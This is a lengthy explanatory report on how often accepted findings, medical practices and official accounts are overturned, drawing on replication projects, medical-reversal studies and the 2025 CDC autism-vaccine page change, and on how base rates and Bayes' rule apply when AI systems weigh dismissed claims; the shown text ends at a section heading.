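# How often accepted accounts are overturned in science, journalism and government, and what this implies for AI systems judging dismissed claims

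## What counts as a reversal, and which rate is being asked for?

Experts, newspapers and governments present many claims as settled, and some of those claims later prove wrong. Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens. Psychologists rerun published experiments, medical researchers look for common treatments that later trials failed to support, philosophers of science list abandoned theories, and legal scholars study convictions that courts have thrown out. Their figures differ a great deal, partly because they count different things. The figures matter for AI systems because people ask them about claims that most authorities reject, and judging those claims requires a starting estimate of how often the authorities are wrong.

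In this report, consensus means the position that most qualified experts, or the responsible official body, present as settled at a given time. A reversal is a later, better-supported judgement that the consensus was wrong. A dismissed claim is one that the relevant experts or officials currently reject or decline to take seriously. It is vindicated if it is later accepted on good evidence.

*Errors in Science*, a Sensible Medicine essay by Jon Agley, Sarah Deemer and David Allison on how research fields go astray, defines consensus more strictly. Under its definition, a consensus exists only where several rigorous studies independently point the same way, whatever scientists agree on. The looser definition is easier to count with. Outsiders can observe what experts and agencies present as settled, but they need expertise to judge the studies behind it. The looser definition also lets in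 more weak claims, so it will probably yield more reversals.

### What can fall

The smallest unit is a single published finding, such as a study's report that a drug lowers blood pressure. Other researchers may test the finding again with new data (replication), or the journal may formally withdraw the paper (retraction).

A recommended practice combines a factual claim with advice. The Sensible Medicine essay separates statements about what is likely true from those about what people should do. Advice can change even when the facts don't. For example, a health service may drop a screening test because it costs too much. A medical reversal is narrower than a change in advice, because it occurs when a randomised trial finds that a practice already in use is no better than a lesser or earlier treatment. Researchers have counted such cases separately.

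Broad theories connect thousands of findings, most of which can survive when the theory is rejected. Philosophers have argued that because many successful past theories proved false, present ones probably will too, an argument known as the pessimistic induction. News reports are based on what a reporter could learn by a deadline, and they are overturned when the outlet corrects them or later reporting contradicts them. Official accounts are what a government, a police force or a court says happened, and they may remain accepted for decades until someone opens the files.

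A failure rate for one of these units does not carry over to another. Suppose ten independent studies support a claim, and each has a 40 percent chance of being mistaken. The chance that all ten are mistaken is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10,000. But studies in one field are rarely independent. Agley, Deemer and Allison describe errors that lead to further errors, as when one team publishes with a faulty method and others copy it, and "directional" errors, which bias a whole field in one direction because its members already think something is good or bad. Their example is the belief that gardening reduces obesity. A 2023 synthesis credited school gardening with improved body mass index, citing some work that had not measured it or had found no change. A 2025 review then cited the synthesis.

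If there is a 5 percent chance that one shared flaw spoils all ten studies, the chance that all ten are mistaken is about 5 percent, and the 1 in 10,000 adds almost nothing. How often a well-supported consensus fails therefore depends mostly on how often whole fields share an error, which retests of single findings do not measure directly.

### Changes that are not reversals

A refinement keeps the accepted claim but improves a number or narrows the claim's scope. If researchers first estimate that a drug prevents 30 percent of heart attacks and later settle on 20 percent, they still accept that it works. The line between refinement and reversal is a matter of judgement, and a researcher who counts every shrunken effect as a reversal will report a much higher rate than one who counts only effects that vanish. Loss of interest is a separate category, in which scientists stop working on an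 idea that no one has shown to be wrong.

An official body can also change its position for political reasons, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did on 19 November 2025. Its web page *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) had stated that "no links have been found between any vaccine ingredients and ASD" (autism spectrum disorder). The new version said the agency's earlier denial that vaccines cause autism was "not an evidence-based claim" because research had not ruled out infant vaccines as a cause (FactCheck.org, *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, 2025).

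Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change to the CDC's website, which surprised many of the agency's staff, as Swenson reported in *Kennedy admits that he personally ordered CDC to update website on vaccines* (2025). The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed up with an asterisk. According to a footnote in the revised version of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. Cassidy had backed Kennedy's nomination only after Kennedy promised to keep such statements. In July 2026 the agency replaced the footnote with a line saying that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Cassidy then announced his support for the president's nominee for CDC director, according to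 NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. The page still cited a 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine that its publisher had retracted that May.

Expert judgement stayed the same. On 27 November 2025, eight days after the change, a World Health Organization (WHO) committee examined 31 studies published since 2010 and again found no causal link between vaccines and autism (UN News, *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*, 2025). WHO's *Vaccines, thiomersal and autism spectrum disorder*, a systematic review covering the same years, rated the studies that did report a link as very weak evidence with a high risk of bias. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Kennedy's own research into the causes of autism had produced no evidence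 against vaccines, and that the administration was already carrying out a presidential order to change childhood vaccination.

The revised page's argument is partly accurate. As the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* points out, official reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Someone could fairly conclude that the old blanket sentence went further than the studies of that vaccine allow. Narrowing the sentence would have been a refinement. But having too little evidence about one vaccine does not show that it causes autism, and researchers have also tested the suspected ingredients directly. A 2025 study of more than 1.2 million Danish children found no association between autism and the aluminium in vaccines.

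The revised page cites one result from that study, a 67 percent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born in certain years. According to the same FactCheck.org article, the journal's editor had already responded that the secondary analyses made over 540 comparisons, so some would look significant by chance alone. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 540 comparisons with no real effect would produce about 27 such results on average.

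The CDC's change was therefore not a reversal, because it came without strong new evidence. Kennedy's motive does not settle this, since a politically driven edit could coincide with such evidence. The definition of consensus includes both the official body and the experts, and here only the official body changed its position. A researcher who counted reversals by comparing old and new agency web pages would wrongly record one in November 2025, and another if a later administration restored the old text. An AI system that treated the agency's current page as the expert view would make the same mistake.

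### Numerator, denominator and follow-up

Every reversal rate needs a numerator (the number of claims overturned), a denominator (the number of claims that could have been overturned) and a follow-up period (how long the claims were tracked).

Take an invented set of 1,000 accepted claims. Researchers pick out the 100 that look most doubtful and test them again, and 40 fail. It is true that 40 percent of the tested claims failed. It is also true that at least 4 percent of all the claims are wrong, if each failure exposes a false claim, because 40 of the 1,000 have already fallen and nobody has checked the other 900. The overall figure depends on what those 900 are like:

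| Share of the 900 untested claims that are wrong | Wrong claims in total | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4% |
| 2% | 58 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 130 | 13% |
| 40% | 400 | 40% |

The 40 percent applies to accepted claims in general only in the bottom row, which assumes that the doubtful claims are no worse than the rest, even though the researchers chose them because they looked worse. This distortion is selection for testing, and it arises because the claims people choose to recheck are not a random sample of all claims. It can also make the measured rate too low, if researchers prefer to retest famous results that have already survived some scrutiny.

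Even the 4 percent floor may be too high, because a failed retest can itself be a mistake. Suppose every false claim fails its retest, but so does one true claim in ten, because of small samples or bad luck. Then about 33 false claims among the 100 would produce 40 failures, since about 7 of the 67 true claims would also fail. The floor would drop to about 3.3 percent.

The reversal rate also depends on how long a study follows the claims. If 4 percent of the claims still accepted at the start of each decade are overturned during it, about 18 percent of the original claims will have been overturned after fifty years, so a five-year study and a fifty-year study of the same field can report very different rates and both be correct. False claims that nobody rechecks are not counted as reversals, so a low rate may reflect sound claims or merely a lack of checking.

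### From a rate to a probability

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of cases, called the reference class. A prior is the probability one gives a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it, and it often comes from a base rate. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

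Bayes' rule combines them. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. Suppose that 4 percent of the accepted claims in some reference class are wrong, and that a new study contradicts one of them. The prior odds that this claim is wrong are 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. If the study's result is six times more probable when the accepted claim is wrong than when it is right, the posterior odds are 6 to 24, or 1 to 4. The probability of error has risen from 4 percent to 20 percent, but the accepted claim is still probably correct.

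If the claim instead belongs with the 100 doubtful ones, and we count the 40 failures as real errors, the prior odds that it is wrong become 40 to 60. The same study raises them to 4 to 1, so the accepted claim is now 80 percent likely to be wrong. This result differs from the earlier one only because the reference class changed. Whatever made the claim look doubtful is already included in the higher prior, so anyone who then cites the same doubts as fresh evidence counts them twice.

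Probabilities of this kind can be checked once enough cases have resolved. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the claims given a 20 percent chance will prove true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 20 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

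### A wrong consensus and a right rival

The chance that a consensus is wrong is usually much higher than the chance that a particular claim contradicting it is right. The rival claim can be true only if the consensus is false, and even then some other alternative may be true instead, including one that nobody has proposed. The two chances are equal only when the dismissed claim simply denies the accepted one, as in "this drug does not work".

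The vaccine dispute includes several rival explanations of this kind. Critics first suspected the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, then the mercury-based preservative thimerosal, and later aluminium and the number of vaccines given. Evidence that some vaccine contributed to autism would overturn the blanket denial, but it would not show which, if any, of these explanations was correct.

The two rates also have different denominators. The earlier example had 40 failures among 1,000 accepted claims. If those failures are real, the other 960 claims hold up, and each accepted claim had five dismissed rivals, then there are 5,000 dismissed claims. If one of the five rivals was right in 20 of the failures, and nobody had suggested the truth in the other 20, then 4 percent of the accepted claims were wrong and 0.4 percent of the dismissed claims were right. But a historian who studied only the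 40 failures would find that a dismissed rival was right in half of them.

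## How often do published findings fail when they are tested again?

When researchers repeat a published study in the social and behavioural sciences, they confirm the original result about half the time. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers against new evidence. The study was part of SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to find out whether people and machines can predict which claims will hold up.

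### How SCORE chose its claims

The team began with a random sample of 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. It spread the sample across journals and years so that none dominated, then made 1,500 of the papers eligible for replication.

After the original sample was drawn, selection was no longer random, because each paper needed a research team with the right skills, equipment and time. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, about 11 percent of those eligible. Psychology made up 24 percent of the original sample but 35 percent of the completed replications, while political science fell from 14 percent to 9 percent.

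This is a fairly mild form of selection for testing, because the teams picked studies they could afford to repeat rather than ones they distrusted. Tyner and colleagues note that expensive research could plausibly be more reliable than cheap research, less reliable or about the same. Without some assumption about how they compare, we can infer very little from the results about the 1,500 eligible papers as a group. The failure rate would be 5.5 percent if every untested paper would have replicated, and 95 percent if none would have.

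The sample also excluded qualitative research and contained only positive results, meaning claims that some effect or relationship exists.

The replication teams used the original materials where they could. Before the work began, reviewers, including an author of the original study if one was willing, commented on each plan, and the teams registered the plans publicly. Some teams collected new data, while others found existing datasets that the original authors had not used. The success rates were similar, at 47.8 percent with new data and 51.4 percent with existing data.

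### What the replications found

The main test of success was whether the replication found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. A result is usually called significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time when no effect exists. Some papers supplied several claims, so the team also calculated results with each paper counting once, which produces fractions of papers.

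| Result of the replication | Papers | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, same pattern as the original | 80.8 (49.3%) | 151 (55.1%) |
| No significant effect | 66.2 (40.4%) | 98 (35.8%) |
| Significant, opposite pattern | 16.0 (9.7%) | 24 (8.8%) |

These counts leave out one paper and one claim. Of the 82.2 papers that failed to replicate (the two lower rows), 16.0, or about a fifth, had a significant replication result in the opposite direction. For the rest, the replication found no clear effect. The share is also about a fifth when counted by claim (24 of 122 failures).

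If a paper reports that a teaching method helps pupils and the finding fails to replicate, the replication most likely found no detectable effect. Only about one replication in ten would support a critic who had said the method does harm.

If none of the 164 effects existed, chance would produce significant results in the opposite direction in about 2.5 percent of the replications, or four papers. The teams found sixteen. Some effects may really reverse in another population or decade, and some of the original studies or replications may contain mistakes.

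The effects were also smaller in the replications. Where possible, Tyner and colleagues expressed each effect as a correlation, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so the typical share fell from about 6 percent to 1 percent. These medians include both effects that vanished and effects that held up.

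Some shrinkage was inevitable because the team had chosen only positive results, and a study is more likely to reach significance when chance has inflated its estimate. But about 90 percent of all the results in a subsample of 200 papers were significant, so the team's rule cannot have excluded many. Most of the filtering probably happens earlier, when researchers and journals decide what to publish.

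The success rate depends heavily on how one defines success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. Five of them show why:

| Definition of success | Papers that pass |
|---|---|
| The original and new data, combined, show the effect | 74.8% |
| The new estimate lies in the range one would predict, given the precision of both studies | 51.2% |
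| The new result is significant and has the same pattern | 49.3% |
| The new estimate lies inside the original study's 95% confidence interval | 38.6% |
| The original estimate lies inside the new study's 95% confidence interval | 28.6% |

The definition in the top row is lenient because it reuses the original data, which were already positive. The definition in the bottom row is strict because a large replication has a narrow confidence interval (the range of effect sizes compatible with its data). The original estimate will often fall outside that interval when the effect is real but smaller than first reported, and it can also do so when the effect is larger. Quoting the 28.6 percent as the share of true findings would therefore treat many findings as overturned when the replication only revised the size of the effect.

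Economics had the lowest rate of any discipline, at 42.5 percent of 24 papers, and education had the highest, at 63.1 percent of 13. With so few papers, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the differences between disciplines were too small to be useful.

### Rechecking the original data

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeating the same analysis on the same data gives the published result. The team sampled 600 papers but could not get the data from the authors for 76 percent of them. They checked 143 papers, in some cases by rebuilding the dataset from its original sources. Their results matched the published numbers precisely in 53.6 percent of these papers and at least approximately in 73.5 percent.

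Much of the mismatch probably comes from missing information. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), a summary by the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated the replications, reports that analysts with both the data and the computer code at least approximately matched the results of 91 percent of papers. When they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, the figure was 38 percent.

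In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel and colleagues tested whether published findings hold when other researchers analyse the same data. They took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave each study's data to at least five analysts, who worked independently and chose their own methods. Of these reanalyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite. They agreed less often with the original on the size of the effect. Only 34 percent came within a narrow margin of the published figure, and 57 percent came within a margin four times wider.

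About one in thirteen disagreements ended in opposite conclusions when analysts shared the same data, compared with one in five failures when researchers used new data. The two studies covered different sets of papers, but the gap suggests that an analyst's choices can erase a result much more easily than reverse it.

None of these checks can replace the others. According to the Center for Open Science, the different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper whose calculations are correct may still fail when tested with new data.

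### Other replication projects

SCORE's main result agrees with about a decade of earlier work in the same fields. Tyner and colleagues report that across several projects with hundreds of replications in total, including a large 2015 test of psychology experiments, about half of the well-powered attempts succeeded. Effects in the replications were about half as large as in the original studies. A 2021 project on preclinical cancer biology, the laboratory work that comes before human trials, had similar results.

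Other projects in laboratory biology have reported lower success rates. The drug companies Amgen and Bayer each tried to reproduce dozens of prominent findings, mostly about cancer. Amgen succeeded with 11 percent and Bayer with 25 percent. Companies check findings that might lead to a drug, so these were far from a random sample.

A group of 56 Brazilian laboratories repeated experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers published between 1998 and 2017. Each experiment used one of three common techniques: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze that gauges anxiety in rodents. A committee that had not seen the results excluded replications with serious flaws, which left 45 experiments. Nine of them, or 20 percent, gave a significant result in the original direction. In 19 experiments, or 42 percent, at least half of the laboratories involved judged the replication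 a success, though many of them used loose criteria. The median difference between the groups compared was 80 percent in the original papers and 8 percent in the replications.

Weak tests explain part of the low Brazilian rate. Measurements varied more in the replications than the original papers had suggested, so many replications were less likely to detect an effect than the organisers had planned. Among the 35 experiments with adequate sensitivity, 26 percent succeeded. Only 2 of the 45 experiments, about 6 percent of the failures, had a significant result in the opposite direction, so SCORE's figure of one-fifth may not apply to other fields.

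*Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* describes a smaller project, in which several laboratories ran the same experiments and compared each laboratory's result with the combined one. In 10 of 12 cases, the single laboratory's result matched the combined result on whether the treatment had an effect, and in 7 of 12 it also matched on the size of the effect. These figures are not comparable with SCORE's, because the results were checked against the laboratories' own pooled data, not against published findings, which journals prefer to be positive.

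### One field, including the claims nobody had retested

The immunologist Bruno Lemaitre, of the Swiss university EPFL, tried to cover nearly all the main papers in one small field, the immune system of the fruit fly, whereas most replication projects take a small sample from a large literature. According to EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases*, the project, called ReproSci, took six years. The team extracted 1,006 major claims from 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011 and searched later publications for evidence that confirmed or contradicted them.

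In *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability*, Lemaitre and colleagues classed 61 percent of the claims they examined as verified and about 7 percent as challenged, meaning contradicted by later evidence. Another 23.8 percent had never been retested, and the rest had partial or conflicting support.

Those totals include the results of the project's own experiments. Before those experiments, published evidence had contradicted only 31 of the claims, and 285 had no published follow-up. Researchers in nine laboratories tested 45 of the 285, and 38 failed. Their results raised the number of challenged claims from 31 to 69, or from 3.1 to 6.9 percent of the total.

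The team chose 31 of the 45 claims because they looked suspicious, and all 31 failed. It chose the other 14 because they were easy to test, and 7 of those failed. Lemaitre and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that a claim could count as suspicious because the host laboratory had already tried and failed to confirm it, because scientists disputed it at meetings, or because it had appeared in a leading journal and nobody had followed it up. Some of the 31 failures therefore only documented better what people in the field already knew. Because the 45 claims were not a random sample, their overall failure rate of 84 percent (38 of 45) cannot be applied to the claims that remain untested.

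There are 240 of those, and the field's true failure rate depends on them:

| Share of the 240 untested claims that are false | Failed claims in total | Share of all 1,006 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 6.9% |
| Half | 189 | 18.8% |
| All | 309 | 30.7% |

The middle row is only an illustration. Its 50 percent failure rate comes from the 14 claims that were easy to test, which may be more or less likely to be right than the others. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, with so few claims, 7 failures would be compatible with a true rate of about 23 to 77 percent, which would put the total between 12 and 25 percent.

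The team judged that 111 of the untested claims fit current knowledge and 22 conflict with it, but could not classify the other 107. Counting the 22 and half of the 107 as false puts the overall share of false claims at about 14 percent. In their reply to reviewers, Lemaitre and colleagues estimated the rate at 10 to 20 percent.

All of these figures depend on the verdicts on the other claims being correct. One of the journal's reviewers objected that published studies had confirmed about 84 percent of the claims that anyone followed up, whereas the project's own experiments confirmed 16 percent of the claims they tested. The team chose doubtful claims to test, which could explain the difference. It could also arise because fly researchers tend to find what they expect, or because they publish confirmations and shelve failures. Separating these explanations would require new tests of a random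 sample of claims, which nobody has run.

Lemaitre also had a personal stake, because he had co-authored 44 of the 400 papers. The team posted every verdict on a public website and invited specialists to object, and it changed only three verdicts in response to their comments. This is somewhat reassuring, but the team acknowledges that many laboratory heads were reluctant to take part or had little interest in reopening old claims.

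### Why a failed replication does not prove a claim false

SCORE's replications had a median chance of 99.6 percent of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported. But original estimates tend to be too high, and this chance, called statistical power, drops quickly when the real effect is smaller. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10, the median in the replications, and a team studies 545 people, the median sample size. Its power is then only about 65 percent, so it would miss the effect about one time in three.

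This changes what the overall success rate implies. Suppose, for simplicity, that every false claim has no effect behind it and passes the test 2.5 percent of the time. If the replications detect 95 percent of true effects, a success rate of 49.3 percent means that about 49 percent of the claims are false, and nearly every failed replication (95 percent) is of a false claim. If they detect only 65 percent of true effects, the same success rate means that about 25 percent of the claims are false, and slightly more than half of the failures are true claims that the replication missed. SCORE's result is compatible with both cases, so reading "half failed to replicate" as "half are false" assumes that the replications detect nearly all true effects.

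Replications can also differ from the original study in important ways. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama to prompt a political reaction. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice rests on an assumption about why the original effect occurred, and if that assumption is wrong, the new study tests a different claim.

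A successful replication can also mislead if both studies share a flaw. Early experiments on fruit flies used a commercial preparation of lipopolysaccharide, a molecule from the outer coat of some bacteria, and seemed to show that it switches on one of the fly's main immune pathways. When researchers used highly purified bacterial components, they found that the trigger was peptidoglycan, a different molecule. A laboratory that repeated the early experiments with the same product could well have got the same result and drawn the same wrong conclusion. ReproSci tried to catch such errors by testing conclusions with different methods, such as newly made mutant flies, while SCORE mostly stayed closer to the original design. This difference is another reason not to compare their failure rates directly.

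### A single finding is not a consensus

SCORE sampled claims from papers regardless of whether other experts accepted them. Many were the first report of an effect, and some had probably persuaded few people besides their authors. The replication rate of 49.3 percent is therefore a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a new positive finding in a well-known social science journal will replicate. Like any rate for single findings, it does not apply to settled positions, which usually rest on several studies.

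The fruit fly project comes a little closer to measuring accepted knowledge, because it recorded what later researchers concluded about each claim. Before the team's own experiments, 721 of the 1,006 claims had some published follow-up, and later papers had contradicted 31 of those 721, or 4.3 percent. Counting unpublished failures would raise that figure, but it is far below the failure rate among the 14 claims that had no published follow-up and that the team chose only because they were easy to test.

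A claim can be well known without having been checked. Lemaitre and colleagues classed as challenged the claim that an enzyme called Duox helps flies kill microbes, although other papers had cited the original article more than 600 times. An outsider who judged acceptance by counting citations would have thought the claim was established.

Low replication rates also weaken the case for many dismissed claims. People who reject an expert position often cite a single study with a surprising positive result. If that study resembles the ones SCORE tested, it has roughly an even chance of replicating, even before considering the studies that disagree with it. The chance is lower for a result picked from hundreds of comparisons, such as the link between aluminium and Asperger's syndrome on the CDC's revised page. Anyone who cites replication rates against a consensus has to apply them to the dissenting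 study too, and they usually weaken that study more, because other studies also support the consensus.

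## How often does medicine abandon a practice it had adopted?

A medical practice in regular use is closer to a consensus than a single finding is, because doctors act on it and professional bodies often recommend it. When researchers test such a practice in a trial, they find it no better than a lesser or earlier treatment in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of cases. But when US heart specialists revised 619 of their firmest recommendations, they directly reversed only two. Both results can be right, because the first comes from practices that researchers tested in trials and the second from the firmest recommendations in one specialty.

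### How researchers identify a reversal

The largest count comes from Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. The team went through 7,036 original articles in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* (2003 to 2017) and *The New England Journal of Medicine* (2011 to 2017), and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. Keep the randomised trials of a medical practice, such as a drug, an operation or a screening test. This left 3,017.
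2. Remove the 1,373 trials of novel practices, meaning those that doctors used only inside trials. This left 1,644 trials of established practices.
3. Remove the 1,229 trials with positive or inconclusive results. This left 415 in which the practice had failed to beat the alternative.
4. Look for a systematic review, which combines the trials on a question, and remove any case where the review contradicts the trial. This removed 19 and left 396 reversals.

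Two people made each decision independently, a third settled disagreements, and four physicians checked the final list.

One entry concerns the tight, thigh-length stockings that national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. Few trials had tested them in patients who had just had a stroke. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 such patients, clots formed in 10 percent of those who wore the stockings and 10.5 percent of those who did not. Adverse events were more common with the stockings (5 percent) than without them (1 percent). A systematic review published the next year also found no support for using them routinely.

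Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. They were inconclusive on 109, and the team found no review for the other 78, so these 187 reversals depend mainly on one trial each. If we count only the confirmed reversals, the share of the 1,644 trials that reversed an established practice falls from 24 to 13 percent.

### The same reversals with two denominators

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) had earlier used a similar method in *A decade of reversal* to review articles in *The New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. They found 1,344 articles about a medical practice, of which 981 examined a new practice and 363 tested an established one. Of the 363, 146 (40.2 percent) reversed the practice, 138 (38.0 percent) reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive.

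*Cross-sectional evaluation of medical reversals among National Institute of Health guideline practices* (Kacew, Haslam and colleagues, 2024) examined US guidance on COVID-19 from the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agencies made 224 recommendations for a new practice. The researchers found randomised trials of 72 of these and judged that trials had contradicted 25. Those 25 included convalescent plasma (a blood product from recovered patients), full-dose blood thinners and hydroxychloroquine. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation that June.

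Each study gives two quite different rates, depending on the denominator:

| Study | Reversals | Adopted practices put to the test | Share reversed | Wider group | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 363 articles | 40% | 1,344 articles on any practice | 11% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 1,644 trials | 24% | 3,017 trials of any practice | 13% |
| Kacew and colleagues | 25 | 72 recommendations | 35% | 224 recommendations | 11% |

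The lower rates are similar but measure different things. In the first two studies, the wider group includes research on new practices, which can't be reversed because doctors haven't adopted them yet. The 11 and 13 percent are therefore the shares of research in leading journals that overturn existing practice. Both figures would fall if the journals published more trials of new drugs, even if the reliability of established practices did not change.

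In the COVID-19 study, the wider group contains only practices that the agencies recommended, including 152 for which the team found no randomised trial. Assuming the team's verdicts are correct, the failure rate is at least 11 percent, which is the rate if all 152 untested recommendations were sound. If all of them were mistaken, the rate would be 79 percent.

Nobody chose the tested practices at random, so none of the six percentages measures the share of all medicine that is wrong. Few doctors would withhold a treatment with an obvious benefit, such as insulin for type 1 diabetes, to run a trial. The absence of such treatments probably raises the higher percentages. A peer reviewer of the 2019 study suggested that journals are less likely to publish reversals, which may lower the percentages.

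In their introduction, Kacew and colleagues wrote that earlier work had found that "40% of widely adopted medical practices were reversed". The earlier work found reversals in 40 percent of the articles that tested an established practice. Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu co-wrote all three studies, so even the researchers who produced the figure have described it too broadly.

The fall from 40 to 24 percent does not show that medicine became more reliable. Prasad and colleagues classed 27 percent of their articles as tests of established practice, while Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed 54 percent of their trials that way. A looser definition of established practice could add more trials to the denominator and lower the rate. *The New England Journal of Medicine* may also publish an unusual number of studies of new treatments. Chance also affects rates from small samples. *In the Literature*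 (2013) describes a count for 2009 alone that gave a rate of 46 percent, but from only 35 articles.

### Had doctors really adopted these practices?

Referees for the journal *eLife* asked whether the 2019 study's definition of a reversal was too permissive. They suggested that some of the practices might never have been widely used or supported by a guideline. Herrera-Perez and colleagues called this "a fair point". They had counted a practice as established if a guideline included it or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, so actual use could range from occasional to nearly universal. Measuring use would have meant searching administrative health records for every practice, which they said was beyond the project's scope. They added the problem to the paper's stated limitations.

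The listed practices were not all equally well established. Surgeons in the United States were trimming torn knee cartilage in an estimated 465,000 patients a year, and few would dispute that this operation was established. But the list also includes vitamin A supplements for newborn babies in Africa. One international group supported supplements for young infants, while WHO had said there was too little evidence to make a recommendation, so the trial in Ghana hardly overturned a consensus. The same is true of wearable activity trackers for weight loss, which were popular with consumers and needed no doctor's approval.

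Some practices were also counted as reversed on uncertain evidence. In a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, 17 percent fewer women died of breast cancer in the screened group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 34 percent fewer deaths to 4 percent more. The team counted this as a reversal because the difference was not statistically significant, but the interval includes a substantial benefit. The verdict against the sleeping pill zopiclone for older adults came from a trial of 46 people, only 16 of whom took the drug. In the COVID-19 study, the verdict against N95 masks for health workers came from a single trial of 1,009 people.

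More than one trial can test the same practice. Two of the 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail concern the same operation, heart bypass surgery on a beating heart, so the number of separate practices must be somewhat below 396. Kacew and colleagues similarly counted several drugs twice, once for hospital patients and once for people at home.

These problems mostly suggest that 24 percent overestimates how often a trial overturns a well-established practice. But the team may have missed some reversals, because it set aside inconclusive trials, and a trial that cannot detect a small benefit may also miss a small harm.

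### Following trial results forward

Another approach is to start with trial results and check whether later evidence contradicts them. One team took 408 randomised trials from 2002 to 2005 that an alert service had summarised for family doctors, and in 2019 compared each result with an up-to-date clinical reference work. The team judged that 35 results (9 percent) had been reversed over 12 to 17 years, 359 had not, and 14 were unclear.

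In 18 of the 35 cases, a treatment that had looked better than the alternative later looked no better. In the other 17, a treatment that had seemed to offer no advantage turned out to have one. For example, a 2003 trial in 184 children with sore throats found that the steroid dexamethasone made no important difference to how soon their pain eased, but a 2009 analysis of eight trials found that steroids brought relief about six hours sooner. A count of medical reversals would miss cases like this one, because it includes only practices that doctors already use.

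If we count only treatments that lost their apparent advantage, the rate is 4.4 percent (18 of 408), about a ninth of the 40 percent that Prasad and colleagues reported. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of cases. The alert service's editors scanned 102 journals for trials with a low risk of bias and outcomes that matter to patients, so these treatments had already been through a good trial. Many of the practices in the reversal studies had entered medicine on weaker evidence, and some were facing their first rigorous test.

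The 9 percent may also be too low. The team did not separate results that later research had confirmed from results that nobody had retested. If researchers had retested only half of the 408, the reversal rate among those would be about 17 percent.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, followed more famous studies. He took every clinical study of a treatment or preventive measure that had appeared in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 and had collected more than 1,000 citations. There were 49, of which 45 reported a benefit. He then looked for later research that was either of comparable size or better designed:

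| What later research found | Studies |
|---|---|
| No benefit | 7 (16%) |
| A benefit at most half as large, or more limited in duration or scope | 7 (16%) |
| A similar benefit | 20 (44%) |
| No adequate later research | 11 (24%) |

Excluding the 11 unchecked studies raises the share that later research contradicted to 21 percent. Adding the second row to the first would double the apparent reversal rate by counting refinements as reversals.

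Later research contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 studies that had not assigned treatments at random, but only 9 of the 39 randomised trials. One of the five was the 1991 report from the Nurses' Health Study, which found 44 percent less coronary heart disease among women who had chosen to take hormones after menopause than among those who had not. Doctors encouraged millions of women to start taking hormones, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Flip-Flop Medicine*. Large randomised trials later found no such protection, and one found a higher risk of heart disease. Women who choose a preventive treatment often differ from other women in health and income, and random assignment removes such differences.

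The famous studies do not seem to have been much less reliable than less-cited ones. Ioannidis matched each famous study with a less-cited study from the same journal and year. Later research contradicted or weakened 14 of the 45 famous studies (31 percent) and 10 of the 38 matched studies with a positive result (26 percent). With so few studies, chance could easily explain the difference.

### How often guidelines reverse themselves

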